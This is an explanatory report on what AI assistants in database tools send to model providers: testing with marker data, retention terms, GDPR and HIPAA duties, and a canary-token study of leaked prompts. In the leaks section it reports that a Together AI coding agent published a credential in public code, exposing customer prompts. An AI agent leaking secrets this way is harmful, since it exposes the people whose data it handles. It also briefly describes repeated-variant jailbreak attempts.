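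DBeaver's AI query log is off by default. The option to turn it on is "Write AI queries to debug log" in the provider's advanced settings, according to DBeaver's *AI integration with OpenAI*. The privacy page still uses an older name, "Write GPT queries to debug log". On Windows, the log files are usually in `%APPDATA%\DBeaverData\workspace6\.metadata`, according to DBeaver's *Log files*. For CloudBeaver, an administrator turns on logging in the server's AI settings.

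A local log doesn't record what happens after a request leaves the machine. If the client vendor relays the request through its own server, that server can add instructions, earlier messages or stored information about the database. The log may also omit copies that the client sends elsewhere, such as those for JetBrains' opt-in data collection. It covers only requests sent after someone turns logging on.

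The log is sensitive because it can contain every name, row and password included in a prompt. DBeaver 26.2.5 added an option to remove sensitive text when a user collects diagnostic files, such as for a support request, but this leaves the original logs unchanged. The tester should turn logging off afterwards and delete the logs.

### Testing with marked data

A test database makes the log much easier to interpret. The tester puts a different invented word in each place from which the tool might take text, and then searches the requests for those words. For PostgreSQL, a small version could look like this:

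```
CREATE TABLE test_patients (
  pid   integer PRIMARY KEY,
  name  text,
  ward  text DEFAULT 'marker-default'
);
COMMENT ON COLUMN test_patients.name IS 'marker-comment';
INSERT INTO test_patients VALUES (1, 'marker-row', 'marker-ward');
CREATE VIEW test_view AS
  SELECT pid FROM test_patients WHERE name <> 'marker-view';
```

The tester should create the tables in a program other than the client being tested. If the script that creates them is open in that client, autocomplete may pick up the markers from the script, and the tool would appear to have read them from the database.

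The tester should next use every feature that staff will use, starting a new chat each time. A simple question about the number of patients shows what the tool sends by default. `marker-comment` in the request means that the tool sends comments, and `marker-row` means that it has read a row. A question that depends on how the table stores its values, such as "How many patients are in the surgical ward?", gives an agent a reason to look at the data. The tester should also ask for a summary of a result, an explanation of a query plan, and a fix for the failed `CAST` query above, adapted to the test table. In that last case, `marker-row` can reach the model through the error message alone.

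A second log, on the database side, helps explain what the tester finds. PostgreSQL can record every statement it receives, and Snowflake's *Enabling JDBC Driver Debugging in DBeaver* explains how to get detailed logs from the driver that connects DBeaver to a Snowflake database. If the database log shows a `SELECT` on the patient table just before a request to the model, the tool probably read rows for the assistant, but only the contents of the request show whether the tool sent them.

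One clean result is weak evidence when a model decides which tools to call. The model may read sample rows for a question one time and not the next, so the tester should repeat the questions and vary the wording. The result also applies only to the version tested. Each DBeaver update from 26.2.1 to 26.2.5 changed something in the assistant, and 26.3 began to include index definitions when the model requests a table's details and indexes are enabled. Like a view, an index definition can contain a condition with a literal value.

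### Inspecting network traffic

Network traffic can show transfers that the client does not log. A plain recording of the traffic shows which servers the machine contacted and how much data it sent them, but not the text, because the connection is encrypted. If the documentation describes a direct connection to the model provider, as TablePlus's does, an unexplained transfer to another company should be investigated.

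To read the text, the tester can use an intercepting proxy, a program that decrypts each request, records it and passes it on. This works only if the client trusts the proxy's certificate, and some programs don't. Changing the address where the client sends its requests is often easier. DBeaver has a field for this, and self-hosted Bytebase accepts a custom address for each provider. The tester enters the address of a small server that saves every request before forwarding it to a real model. A real model is needed because a fixed, prepared answer would never cause the client to read a row or run a query. This method misses anything the client sends to other addresses, so it works best together with the list of servers.

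The tester can also miss the request to the model by recording traffic in the wrong place. If the organisation runs its own CloudBeaver or Metabase server, the request leaves from that server, so a recording made on the user's laptop won't include it. If the vendor runs the server, the customer can't record that request at all. Databricks, for example, says it attaches metadata to a request on its way to a model that Databricks hosts, and the traffic from the user's browser may not contain that metadata.

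A tester can still check such products indirectly. The tester turns off query execution, opens a new chat and asks which values the `ward` column contains. If the assistant answers `marker-ward`, the model must have received that value. If it doesn't, the model may still have received the value and left it out of the answer.

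## Checking who receives the data, how long they keep it and what the law requires

The address a database client contacts identifies only the first company to receive a prompt. That company may pass the text on, and every company that handles it has its own storage rules. The quickest way to trace the recipients is to find out who owns the API key, the secret code a model provider uses to identify which account to charge.

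### Tracing the recipients

An organisation that uses its own API key has its own contract with the model provider. If the database client runs on the user's machine and contacts the provider directly, the client's vendor does not see the prompt unless it separately collects a copy. DBeaver refers users to each provider's privacy policy, but that policy often does not apply to business accounts. For example, OpenAI's general privacy policy excludes content that OpenAI processes for API customers. Their services agreement covers that content. DBeaver also asks the user to confirm, once per connection, that it may send metadata. A doctor's confirmation enables the feature but does not create a contract between the hospital and the provider.

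The key also has to come from the right account. A doctor who enters a personal key puts the hospital's prompts under terms that only the doctor accepted. Even a company's official key can belong to an organisation without zero data retention, because Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation registered under an account, according to its *API and data retention*. If the client runs in a browser and the vendor operates the server behind it, the vendor can read the prompts even though the customer supplied the key.

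In the second arrangement, the customer buys the model's services from the client vendor. DbSchema's *What an AI Assistant Sees of Your Database* describes a database design tool that can use credits bought from DbSchema, the customer's own account with one of eight providers, or a local model. A customer who buys credits has no contract with the model provider for those requests, so any retention agreement the customer has with OpenAI or Anthropic does not cover them. Retention depends instead on what the vendor has agreed with the provider.

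Coalesce's *Catalog AI safety*, the privacy page for a database documentation tool, states that Coalesce sends SQL queries, table names and column names to OpenAI under a data processing addendum, and that OpenAI does not train on them. The page gives no retention period, so a customer should assume OpenAI's standard one applies until Coalesce confirms a shorter one. The customer should also ask how long Coalesce keeps its own copy.

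Using a router means that both the router and the host it chooses must read each request. The final recipient is also harder to predict, because the router can send two identical questions to different hosts. OpenRouter does not keep prompts unless the customer opts in to logging, and it lets customers restrict requests to hosts with a zero-retention policy. Vercel, which runs a similar service, assumes that a host stores prompts unless it has a clear agreement with that host, and it rejects a restricted request if no suitable host is available. But Vercel's restriction does not cover requests made with the customer's own provider key, which fall under the customer's agreement with that provider. Requests made with an ordinary OpenAI key are therefore subject to OpenAI's ordinary retention, even when the restriction is on.

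| Arrangement | Whose terms apply | Who can read the prompt | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own API key, direct connection | The provider's business terms | The provider and its subcontractors | Proof of which account issued the key, and that account's retention setting |
| Client vendor's cloud service | The vendor's terms, backed by its contract with the provider | The vendor, the provider and their subcontractors | The vendor's list of subcontractors, its log retention and its agreement with the provider |
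| Router | The router's terms and those of the chosen host | The router, the host and their subcontractors | A fixed list of permitted hosts, and the rule for requests made with the customer's own key |

Here, a company "can read" a prompt if its computers handle the text in readable form. Encryption protects a prompt between two machines, but each recipient has to decrypt it. Some recipients are easy to overlook, such as the network company Cloudflare. OpenAI uses a Cloudflare service so that requests to its US and EU addresses are decrypted inside the chosen region.

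DbSchema argues that buyers should ask what data a tool sends rather than who receives it. This is good advice for table names but incomplete for a hospital, because how the law treats a patient record depends on who receives it and under which contract.

### What the providers promise

Providers make separate promises about training on prompts and storing them. Most of the business services below exclude prompts from training by default, but most also store at least some prompts. The table shows their published terms as of December 2026.

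| Service | Use for training | Default retention | Human review | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Only if the customer opts in | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store more | Possible, unless a special arrangement excludes it | Needs OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic API | Only with express permission | Up to 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged | By approved reviewers, for example of flagged content | On request, but generally not for the newest models |
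| Google Gemini API, paid | No, unless the customer shares logs or takes a discount | 55 days | Google employees may read flagged content | Offered, but customers report no clear way to apply |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Only with permission | Flagged prompts up to 90 days; everything up to 30 days for some models | Google employees may read flagged prompts | Depends on contract, model and settings |
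| Amazon Bedrock | The model's developer receives no prompts | None for many models; up to 30 days for some | AWS staff may read Claude Fable traffic | A setting the customer controls, if the model allows it |

The 30 days in OpenAI's row refer to *abuse monitoring logs*, which the company keeps to find violations of its rules. If a client uses the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface for requests, the company also stores a separate copy of each response for at least 30 days unless the client turns storage off. OpenAI keeps stored conversations, uploaded files and data from a few other features until the customer deletes them.

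Anthropic's pages give different default retention periods. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic does not retain prompts and answers by default, except for certain models. *How long do you store my organization's data?* states that the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. An auditor should plan for 30 days unless the contract is stricter. According to the second page, Anthropic keeps flagged content for up to two years, the flagging system's scores for up to seven, and anything submitted as feedback for five. An analyst who clicks "thumbs down" on a wrong query may therefore extend the time Anthropic keeps the conversation from a month to five years.

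Google has two services with different terms, the Gemini API and Agent Platform. Developers can use the Gemini API with little more than a key. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, it retains prompts, context and output for 55 days. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a separate log for the customer's own use. This log has been on by default for new billed projects since 26 October 2026, and it keeps entries for up to 55 days unless the customer sets a shorter period. Agent Platform, the larger cloud service, logs prompts to ordinary Google models only if an automated check finds something suspicious. Google Cloud exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging by default, but not those who accepted the online terms.

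On Amazon Bedrock, how long Amazon Web Services (AWS) keeps data depends on the model. AWS's *Data retention* lists settings that range from "none" to a mode in which AWS employees may read the content. AWS stores nothing for Claude Opus 4.8 under any of these settings, because that model permits zero retention. For OpenAI's commercial models, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps flagged traffic for up to 30 days. Both pages cover storage and sharing, so a customer still has to check the AWS service terms to find out whether AWS itself trains on the data.

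### What zero data retention leaves out

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention as not keeping prompts or responses after a request is processed. Anthropic defines it as not storing them "at rest", meaning on a disk or other lasting storage, after returning the answer. Both definitions have exceptions, several of which affect database assistants.

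Some features need storage to work. With OpenAI, stored conversations, uploaded files and batches of delayed requests may keep data even in an account with zero retention. Anthropic also excludes some features from zero retention but does not block their use. If an analyst's client uploads an exported table through Anthropic's file service, the table stays there until someone deletes it or it expires. Data that passes through Anthropic's connector for MCP servers, the tool connections described earlier, falls under the standard retention policy. This exclusion does not apply to tools that the client runs on the user's own machine.

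A less obvious exception is the *JSON schema*, which many clients use to make the model reply in a fixed structure. It differs from a database schema, but a client may copy column names or permitted values into it. Anthropic caches the JSON schema for up to 24 hours after its last use, even under zero retention, and warns health customers not to put patient information in it. OpenAI classes such formats as "system data", which it may store outside the region a customer has chosen. Real patient names listed as permitted answers therefore get less protection than they could have elsewhere in the request.

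Companies also disagree on whether temporary copies count as retention. Providers often cache the processed form of a prompt to avoid processing the same long database description again. OpenRouter does not treat a cache held in memory as retention. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache data for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, some Gemini models keep overflow from the cache in persistent storage for up to 24 hours unless the customer disables this. A hospital that needs nothing on disk has to turn that caching off and set `store = false` for one of Google's interfaces, where storage is on by default.

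Retention terms also have safety exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, whatever the customer has agreed. OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its scanner flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. In one variant, its staff may read what its classifiers flag.

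In 2026, some models stopped being available with zero retention. Since 9 June, Anthropic has required 30-day retention for what it calls Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5 and its successors. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question until one works. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations, but approved reviewers can in some cases, such as when an automated system flags a conversation. A log records each access.

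Cloud resellers had to adapt, and their terms changed quickly. In June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that Bedrock customers had to let AWS send their prompts to Anthropic. AWS has since replaced this with review by its own staff, and now states that it does not share the content with Anthropic. According to Google Cloud's page, customers must still enable sharing with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5, but according to Anthropic's page, the retained data stays in Google's environment. Google's page may be out of date, but a customer with confidential data should get written confirmation of whether the data is shared with Anthropic.

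Anthropic and OpenAI are now trying to monitor for misuse without holding readable data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account and sends warnings to the customer's staff. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention, though on Bedrock this option lasts only until 31 December 2026. OpenAI's system, Private Safety Processing, gives OpenAI the category and severity of each alert but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, but by the autumn the two companies' designs looked much alike.

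An approval for a database assistant therefore has to name the model as well as the provider, because users can change models in a client such as DBeaver. Anthropic and AWS enforce the models' different retention terms, so a request to Claude Fable 5 from an account set to zero retention fails with an error. AWS customers can also block every retention mode except "none" across their organisation. The ordinary setting applies to one region at a time, so a hospital that uses both Frankfurt and Dublin has to configure each separately.

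Zero retention may also be hard to obtain. In *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, a thread on Google's support forum, the developer T_tax asked how a paying customer could apply. More than a dozen posts later, other customers were still asking. Google's staff offered private messages, linked to the documentation that had prompted the question, and recommended Agent Platform to customers who wanted to set the controls themselves. A forum overrepresents people with problems, but it is safer for a buyer to assume that the Gemini API's zero retention is unavailable until Google has confirmed it for their project.

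### Consumer accounts and free tiers

The business terms do not protect a doctor who pastes the same question into a personal ChatGPT account. *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation by Cox (2026) for the news site 404 Media, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, including whole conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wanted and rate possible answers to help OpenAI improve the model. This work is separate from the review of dangerous conversations. Cox saw instruction guides, internal messages and actual prompts.

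The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information. OpenAI acknowledges that this filter can miss "uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references", which are very common in database text. A filter may well recognise `Maria Jensen` as a name and still pass on patient number 1042, an admission date and a rare diagnosis. Some prompts also came with a summary of the user's earlier questions, which sometimes included where the person lived.

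Cox's report covers ChatGPT's consumer users and doesn't show that contractors read API traffic. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models. For a hospital, the practical risk is that an employee who finds the approved tool slow will use a personal account for one awkward query.

Free access to an API can also carry consumer-like terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) allowed Google to use prompts from its unpaid service to improve its products, and allowed human reviewers to read them. The current *Data logging and sharing* page still describes unpaid use this way. Someone who enters a free key in a database client gets these terms, but the client looks no different. A 2025 version of the terms made an exception for users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the United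 Kingdom, whose data received the paid protections even on the free service.

Paying customers' data can also fall under the unpaid terms. Google now offers these customers up to 50% off some models, including Gemini 4 Argon, if they let it use their data on those terms. Whoever manages the budget could accept the discount without knowing that the project handles patient records. The 2024 terms also prohibited any use of the API in clinical practice, so a hospital should check whether the current terms still do before it looks at retention.

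### When a court overrides deletion

A court order can override a provider's promise to delete prompts. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and in May 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence. According to The Decoder, the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with zero retention. OpenAI said the zero-retention API customers were exempt because it never stored their prompts and answers.

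OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) explains that OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* adds that the plaintiffs could still access the saved logs. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* shows that the lawsuit was still running in October 2026.

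If a US hospital had used an ordinary API account in July 2025 to summarise a list of patients, OpenAI would normally have deleted the summary in August. The order would have required OpenAI to keep it, even though the hospital had nothing to do with the case and might never have heard of it. The order is the best practical argument for zero retention, because a deletion period can be extended after the data has been sent. Zero retention offers only partial protection, because the company still stores data that falls under the exceptions above, and a court can order it to preserve that data.

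### Duties under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to *personal data*, which is any information relating to a person who is or can be identified. Table and column names rarely qualify, but a literal such as `'Maria Jensen'` does, as does an email address in an error message or an account number in a view definition. A row without a name also qualifies if someone could reasonably work out whom it describes. Health information belongs to a special category that organisations may process only under narrow conditions, such as providing care or, with safeguards, research.

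Even a request that contains only a schema can involve some personal data, because the account and its logs show which employee asked what. This matters much less than exposing a patient's diagnosis, but it means that "no patient data" does not imply "no personal data".

The hospital is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A company that handles the data only on the hospital's behalf is a *processor*. Article 28 requires a contract between them before processing starts. The processor must follow documented instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, help with tasks such as reporting breaches, delete or return the data when the service ends, and allow audits. It may bring in another processor only with the controller's authorisation and on equivalent terms. A hospital that approves a client vendor should therefore see the model provider, and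 any router, on the vendor's list of other processors.

The same model can have a different data processor depending on the service used to access it. Anthropic is the processor for Claude on its own API, on Claude Platform on AWS and in Microsoft Foundry, while Amazon is the processor on Amazon Bedrock. A contract that mentions only "Claude on AWS" therefore does not identify the hospital's processor, because AWS sells access to Claude through both Claude Platform on AWS and Bedrock.

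A provider that uses prompts for its own purposes, such as training its models, becomes a controller of that data rather than just a processor. The hospital would then need a legal basis for giving it patient data, which is hard to find for a query tool. Google's discount in exchange for data is therefore unsuitable for patient records.

Sending personal data outside the European Economic Area requires a further legal basis. The EU accepts transfers to US companies certified under the Data Privacy Framework, an agreement in force since 2023. For other transfers, the parties usually sign standard clauses written by the European Commission and assess whether the destination's laws undermine them. The EU's General Court rejected a challenge to the Framework by the French politician Philippe Latombe in September 2025, and he appealed. Because EU courts struck down two earlier agreements, many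 organisations sign the standard clauses as a fallback.

Regional settings reduce the problem but don't always keep data in the chosen region. OpenAI can store and process requests in Europe for eligible customers who also have one of its special retention arrangements. In some other countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, it offers only regional storage, so it may process prompts elsewhere. Bedrock's feature for spreading requests across regions stores any retained text in the region that handled the request. European regulators also treat remote access from another country as a transfer, so storing data in Frankfurt can still involve a transfer if support staff in the United States can read it.

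### Pseudonymised data after EDPS v SRB

Replacing names with codes seems to avoid these duties. Under the GDPR, this is *pseudonymisation* if someone separately keeps information linking the codes to people. In *EDPS v SRB* (4 September 2025), the EU Court of Justice considered whether such data is still personal for a recipient without that information.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, identifying each author only by a code. Only the SRB could match codes to authors. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them, and the SRB challenged its decision in court.

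The Court of Justice held that a person's opinions are information relating to that person. It also held that pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But whether a controller must tell people who will receive their data depends on the controller's own position when it collects the data. The SRB knew who had written the opinions, so the duty applied even though Deloitte did not know. The case arose under the privacy regulation for EU institutions, whose relevant definitions match the GDPR's.

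For a database assistant, the judgment helps the model provider more than the hospital. If the hospital replaces `Maria Jensen` with `V1` and keeps the key, the record is still personal data for the hospital, so it needs a legal basis to send the record and must name the provider, or its type of company, as a recipient in its privacy notice. The record may also be personal data for the provider, depending on what else the provider can see, such as an admission date or an earlier prompt from the same account in which a doctor typed the name next to the same diagnosis. The hospital would therefore be unwise to rely on the judgment as a reason to skip the processor contract.

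The law may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed adding a version of the relative test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject that change. Anyone who plans to rely on pseudonymisation should check the proposal's current status.

### Duties under US health law

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers most hospitals, health insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It protects *protected health information* (PHI), which is health information that can be linked to an individual. A company that receives, stores or transmits PHI for a hospital is a *business associate*, and the hospital must sign a *business associate agreement* (BAA) with it before sending any. The agreement limits what the company may do with PHI and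 requires it to protect PHI, report breaches and hold its subcontractors to the same terms.

Zero retention does not remove the need for a BAA, because the provider still receives the information. Encryption does not remove it either. Guidance from the US health department treats a cloud company as a business associate even if it stores only encrypted PHI and has no key. HIPAA exempts firms that merely carry data, such as internet providers, but a router that reads a prompt to choose a host probably does not qualify. If a client vendor relays the prompts, the hospital needs a BAA with the vendor, and the vendor needs one with the model provider.

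A signed BAA covers only some of a provider's services. Anthropic now lets eligible customers accept a standard BAA online. It covers ordinary API requests without requiring zero retention, but excludes file storage, batches and the MCP connector, and the API rejects most requests that use an excluded feature. It does not cover Claude Platform on AWS, and a hospital using Bedrock must rely on Amazon's own agreement. Anthropic's BAA covers Claude Code, its programming agent, only in certain configurations. If the hospital uses an ordinary API key, its account must have zero retention. Since the Fable models generally require retention, an analyst who queries patient data through Claude Code with such a key will usually have to use another model. OpenAI accepts PHI on eligible parts of its API under its own agreement, in some arrangements even when it retains the data, but excludes live web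 search.

HIPAA also has its own standard for removing identities, which can be met in two ways. The first is to delete 18 kinds of identifier, including names, record numbers, and all dates related to the patient that are more precise than a year. The second is to have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. Removing the `name` column from `Patients` does not satisfy the first method if `pid` and the admission dates remain.

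US rules may also change. In January 2025 the health department proposed stricter security requirements, including a yearly written confirmation that each business associate has the required technical protections. A hospital signing a long contract should check whether the final rules include this requirement.

### The hospital example under both laws

The doctor's original request contains the schema but no rows, and it identifies no patient. HIPAA therefore does not require a BAA for that request. If a Danish hospital with the same database sent it, the GDPR's rules on health data would not apply either, but the hospital would still have to account for the doctor's own usage data.

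Each hospital approves a tool, not individual requests, and the next doctor may type "Was Maria Jensen admitted in May?" or ask for help with an error message that contains her address. A setting called "schema only" does not reliably block such text. Unless the software has another safeguard that does, the hospital should sign the BAA or the processor contract before anyone uses the tool, so that a careless question does not become an unlawful disclosure. Signing takes little work where the provider offers a standard agreement.

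If the client also adds five complete rows from `Patients`, the prompt contains PHI about five people, and a US hospital needs a BAA with every company in the chain that handles it. Because the doctor wants a count for planning, not to treat those patients, HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule applies, and the hospital must limit the disclosure to what the task needs. The hospital would struggle to argue that a count needs five names and treatments.

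The Danish hospital faces the same objection under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation. It also needs a condition that permits this use of health data, a processor contract, a basis for any transfer abroad and a privacy notice that covers the recipient. If it uses the tool on a large scale, it probably also needs to formally assess the risks to patients before it starts. Sending sample rows is even harder to justify because stored data improved accuracy only slightly in the tests described earlier.

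## How transmitted data has leaked, and what to do after a leak

Customers can rarely see whether a provider keeps to its terms. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested this in 2026 by putting fake secrets into prompts and waiting to see who used them. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reported break-ins at three providers, other theft of prompts, and companies that ignored zero-retention settings.

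### How Dragos traced leaked prompts

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained its own *canary tokens*, which are fake secrets that exist nowhere else. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, lists keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, server names, links and passwords among the tokens. According to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the AWS keys belonged to an empty account, so a thief could not use them to reach anything valuable.

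The team sent each secret in exactly one request and knew where it had sent each one. Suppose it sent a key on 28 October in a prompt to one model, through one router, with zero retention switched on. If someone tries to log in with that key a week later, the team can trace the key to that prompt, model, router and privacy setting.

A visit to a link planted in a prompt doesn't always identify the company that leaked the prompt, because several may have handled it. Comparing the routes that prompts took can help. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) traced about 2,000 routes and reports that automated programs returned to some links two or three days after the request, regardless of which router carried it. The router is therefore an unlikely source of those leaks.

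### Theft at three hosting companies

Attackers had broken into at least three companies that run models for others, and none of the three knew until the researchers told them. The earliest break-in began in mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

In the largest case, attackers took a couple of hundred AWS keys during a few short periods in late October. They stole every request that Dragos sent to that host in those periods, including some that the host had rejected before any model ran. The attackers were therefore copying traffic as it arrived. A promise not to store prompts doesn't protect against this, because the attackers copy each prompt before the host would store it. At the other two hosts, the stolen requests included some marked for zero retention.

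The attackers tested some keys within hours. They made tens of thousands of calls to AWS, looking for stored files and passwords and trying to create new accounts that would keep working after the owner cancelled the stolen key. One attacker appears to have been inside two of the hosts at once, because secrets from both were used on the same rented server.

Dragos could see only the theft of its own prompts. The hosts processed requests from real customers alongside them, and Moore's team thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those requests too. If a hospital's database assistant had used the same host during those periods, the attackers would probably have its patient lists. They might never have looked at the lists, since they seem to have been searching for keys.

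### Sellers who read their customers' prompts

Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. One marketplace for AI models, which Dragos does not name, sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models very cheaply, logged the requests they received and read them.

These sellers looked like private individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, tried to log in to the researchers' test servers by manually entering passwords from two prompts. The same computer then tried several of the AWS keys.

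A customer's traffic could reach this marketplace without the customer choosing it. One of the keys tried in France had gone to a different router, which was passing part of its traffic to the marketplace without telling its customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this. While tracing, the team also found several hundred systems it could not identify and a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens (word fragments) to every prompt. Even a customer whose contract lists every recipient could not have noticed any of this from the answers.

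### Links opened at a Chinese AI company

Moore also describes a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. They opened the links in about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or zero retention. The same thing happened when the prompts went to US companies that resell the lab's models, which suggests that those prompts, or at least the links in them, were being sent back to the lab.

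Moore's report does not name the lab. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, reported a week later that Dragos had identified it as MiniMax. By then MiniMax had published its own notice, saying that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them to check for threats. It acknowledged that the affected requests included zero-retention ones. MiniMax has switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the recorded links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that outsiders had received prompts or answers, apart from the opened links.

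This explanation fits most of the link openings, because scanning links for malware is a normal security practice. It fits two other observations less well. Twenty-four days after one request, somebody posted the secret link from that request in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people opened it within two minutes on six devices in Beijing and Shanghai. After the automatic link openings stopped on 22 October, someone also tried to download private code collections that the prompts had mentioned. MiniMax has not commented on either observation.

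The Hacker News concludes that whoever wrote the Feishu post had the full prompt, because Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link. The evidence for this seems weaker, because MiniMax says its security logs contained links, and an employee could have copied the link from them without seeing the rest of the prompt. Even so, the prompt was not supposed to be kept after the model answered, and people were sharing part of it more than three weeks later.

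A database prompt often contains no links, so this system would have ignored the doctor's question about New York Hospital. But prompts that include rows from a table of documents or scans could contain many links.

### What the router and the hosts disclosed

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and taken zero-retention status away from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's offer of one model. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems and notified all customers who might be affected. It is adapting Dragos's method so it can repeat the tests, and it wants assurances and checks before it restores any endpoint's status.

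OpenRouter removed some of the 125 endpoints as a precaution, so not all of them are proven leaks. It did not name the three providers, and Cornelißen points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has confirmed whether those providers are the same three that attackers broke into.

OpenRouter's page does link to notices from three companies. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) is one of them, and Cornelißen summarises all three:

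| Company | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published a credential for a private store of prompt samples, and someone downloaded them | Three models, mainly on 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that was running without its full protections, and could read requests during processing | One DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, from 21 October to 8 November 2026 |
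| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | No period given |

Together AI's case shows how an ordinary stored copy can leak. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the samples with authorisation for routine software testing. The coding agent then included the credential in code it added to a public project. The intruder searched the samples for credentials and got five decoys planted by security researchers, along with the customers' text. Together AI has since made zero retention the default for new accounts. That would have helped somewhat here, but not against the attacker at Phala, who could read requests while the server was processing them.

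Larger stores of conversations have leaked in incidents unrelated to Dragos's work. Abdullahi (2026) reported in October, in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*, that the AI service 302.ai had exposed private chats and business documents.

Customers who stay with OpenRouter can limit which hosts receive their prompts. The setting `provider.data_collection` defaults to `allow`, which permits hosts that may store prompts, and changing it to `deny` excludes them. Setting `provider.zdr` to `true` restricts a request to zero-retention endpoints. The account option against training still permits hosts that keep prompts without training on them. Dragos recommends choosing hosts by name, checking that a privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoiding reseller marketplaces.

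### How far the findings apply to database tools

The study doesn't provide a leak rate. Dragos chose where to send its prompts, and a different mix of routers and hosts would have produced a different result, so dividing the couple of hundred keys stolen in the largest case by the two million prompts gives a figure (0.01%) that means very little. At the affected host, the rate was 100% during the bad periods and may have been zero before them.

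The method also misses anyone who reads a prompt but doesn't use the bait. A competitor who copied a customer list would have no reason to try an AWS key, and a nosy employee at a host might read a patient's diagnosis and do nothing with it. The number of leaks Dragos found is therefore a minimum for the routes it tested.

The study offers little evidence on whether data leaks when a hospital connects directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google under its own contract. No one has publicly tied any of the break-ins to those companies' direct services, and Moore's team considers a direct connection to the provider the least exposed way to use a remote model. The team did see large US providers revisit links after a request. One kept visiting a link for more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has an obvious reason to open links, so these visits are poor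 evidence of a leak, but they do show that the provider kept the link after the request.

The prompts also differed from database prompts in that they contained secrets a thief can recognise and use automatically, while a thief has to read and understand a schema before it is useful. A password in a prompt is probably at far greater risk than a column name sent the same way. Patient records are somewhere in between, because they are easy to recognise and harmful to expose, but a thief cannot use them within seconds.

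The study is a strong reason to avoid sending confidential data through long or unknown chains of companies, and to keep credentials out of prompts on every route, though it doesn't justify banning every remote model.

### Flaws in gateways an organisation runs itself

Some organisations avoid outside routers by running a *gateway*, such as the widely used LiteLLM, on their own servers to pass requests from many tools to several model providers. A gateway means one fewer outside company handles the requests, but it also puts the provider keys in one place, and often the prompts too if the administrator has enabled logging.

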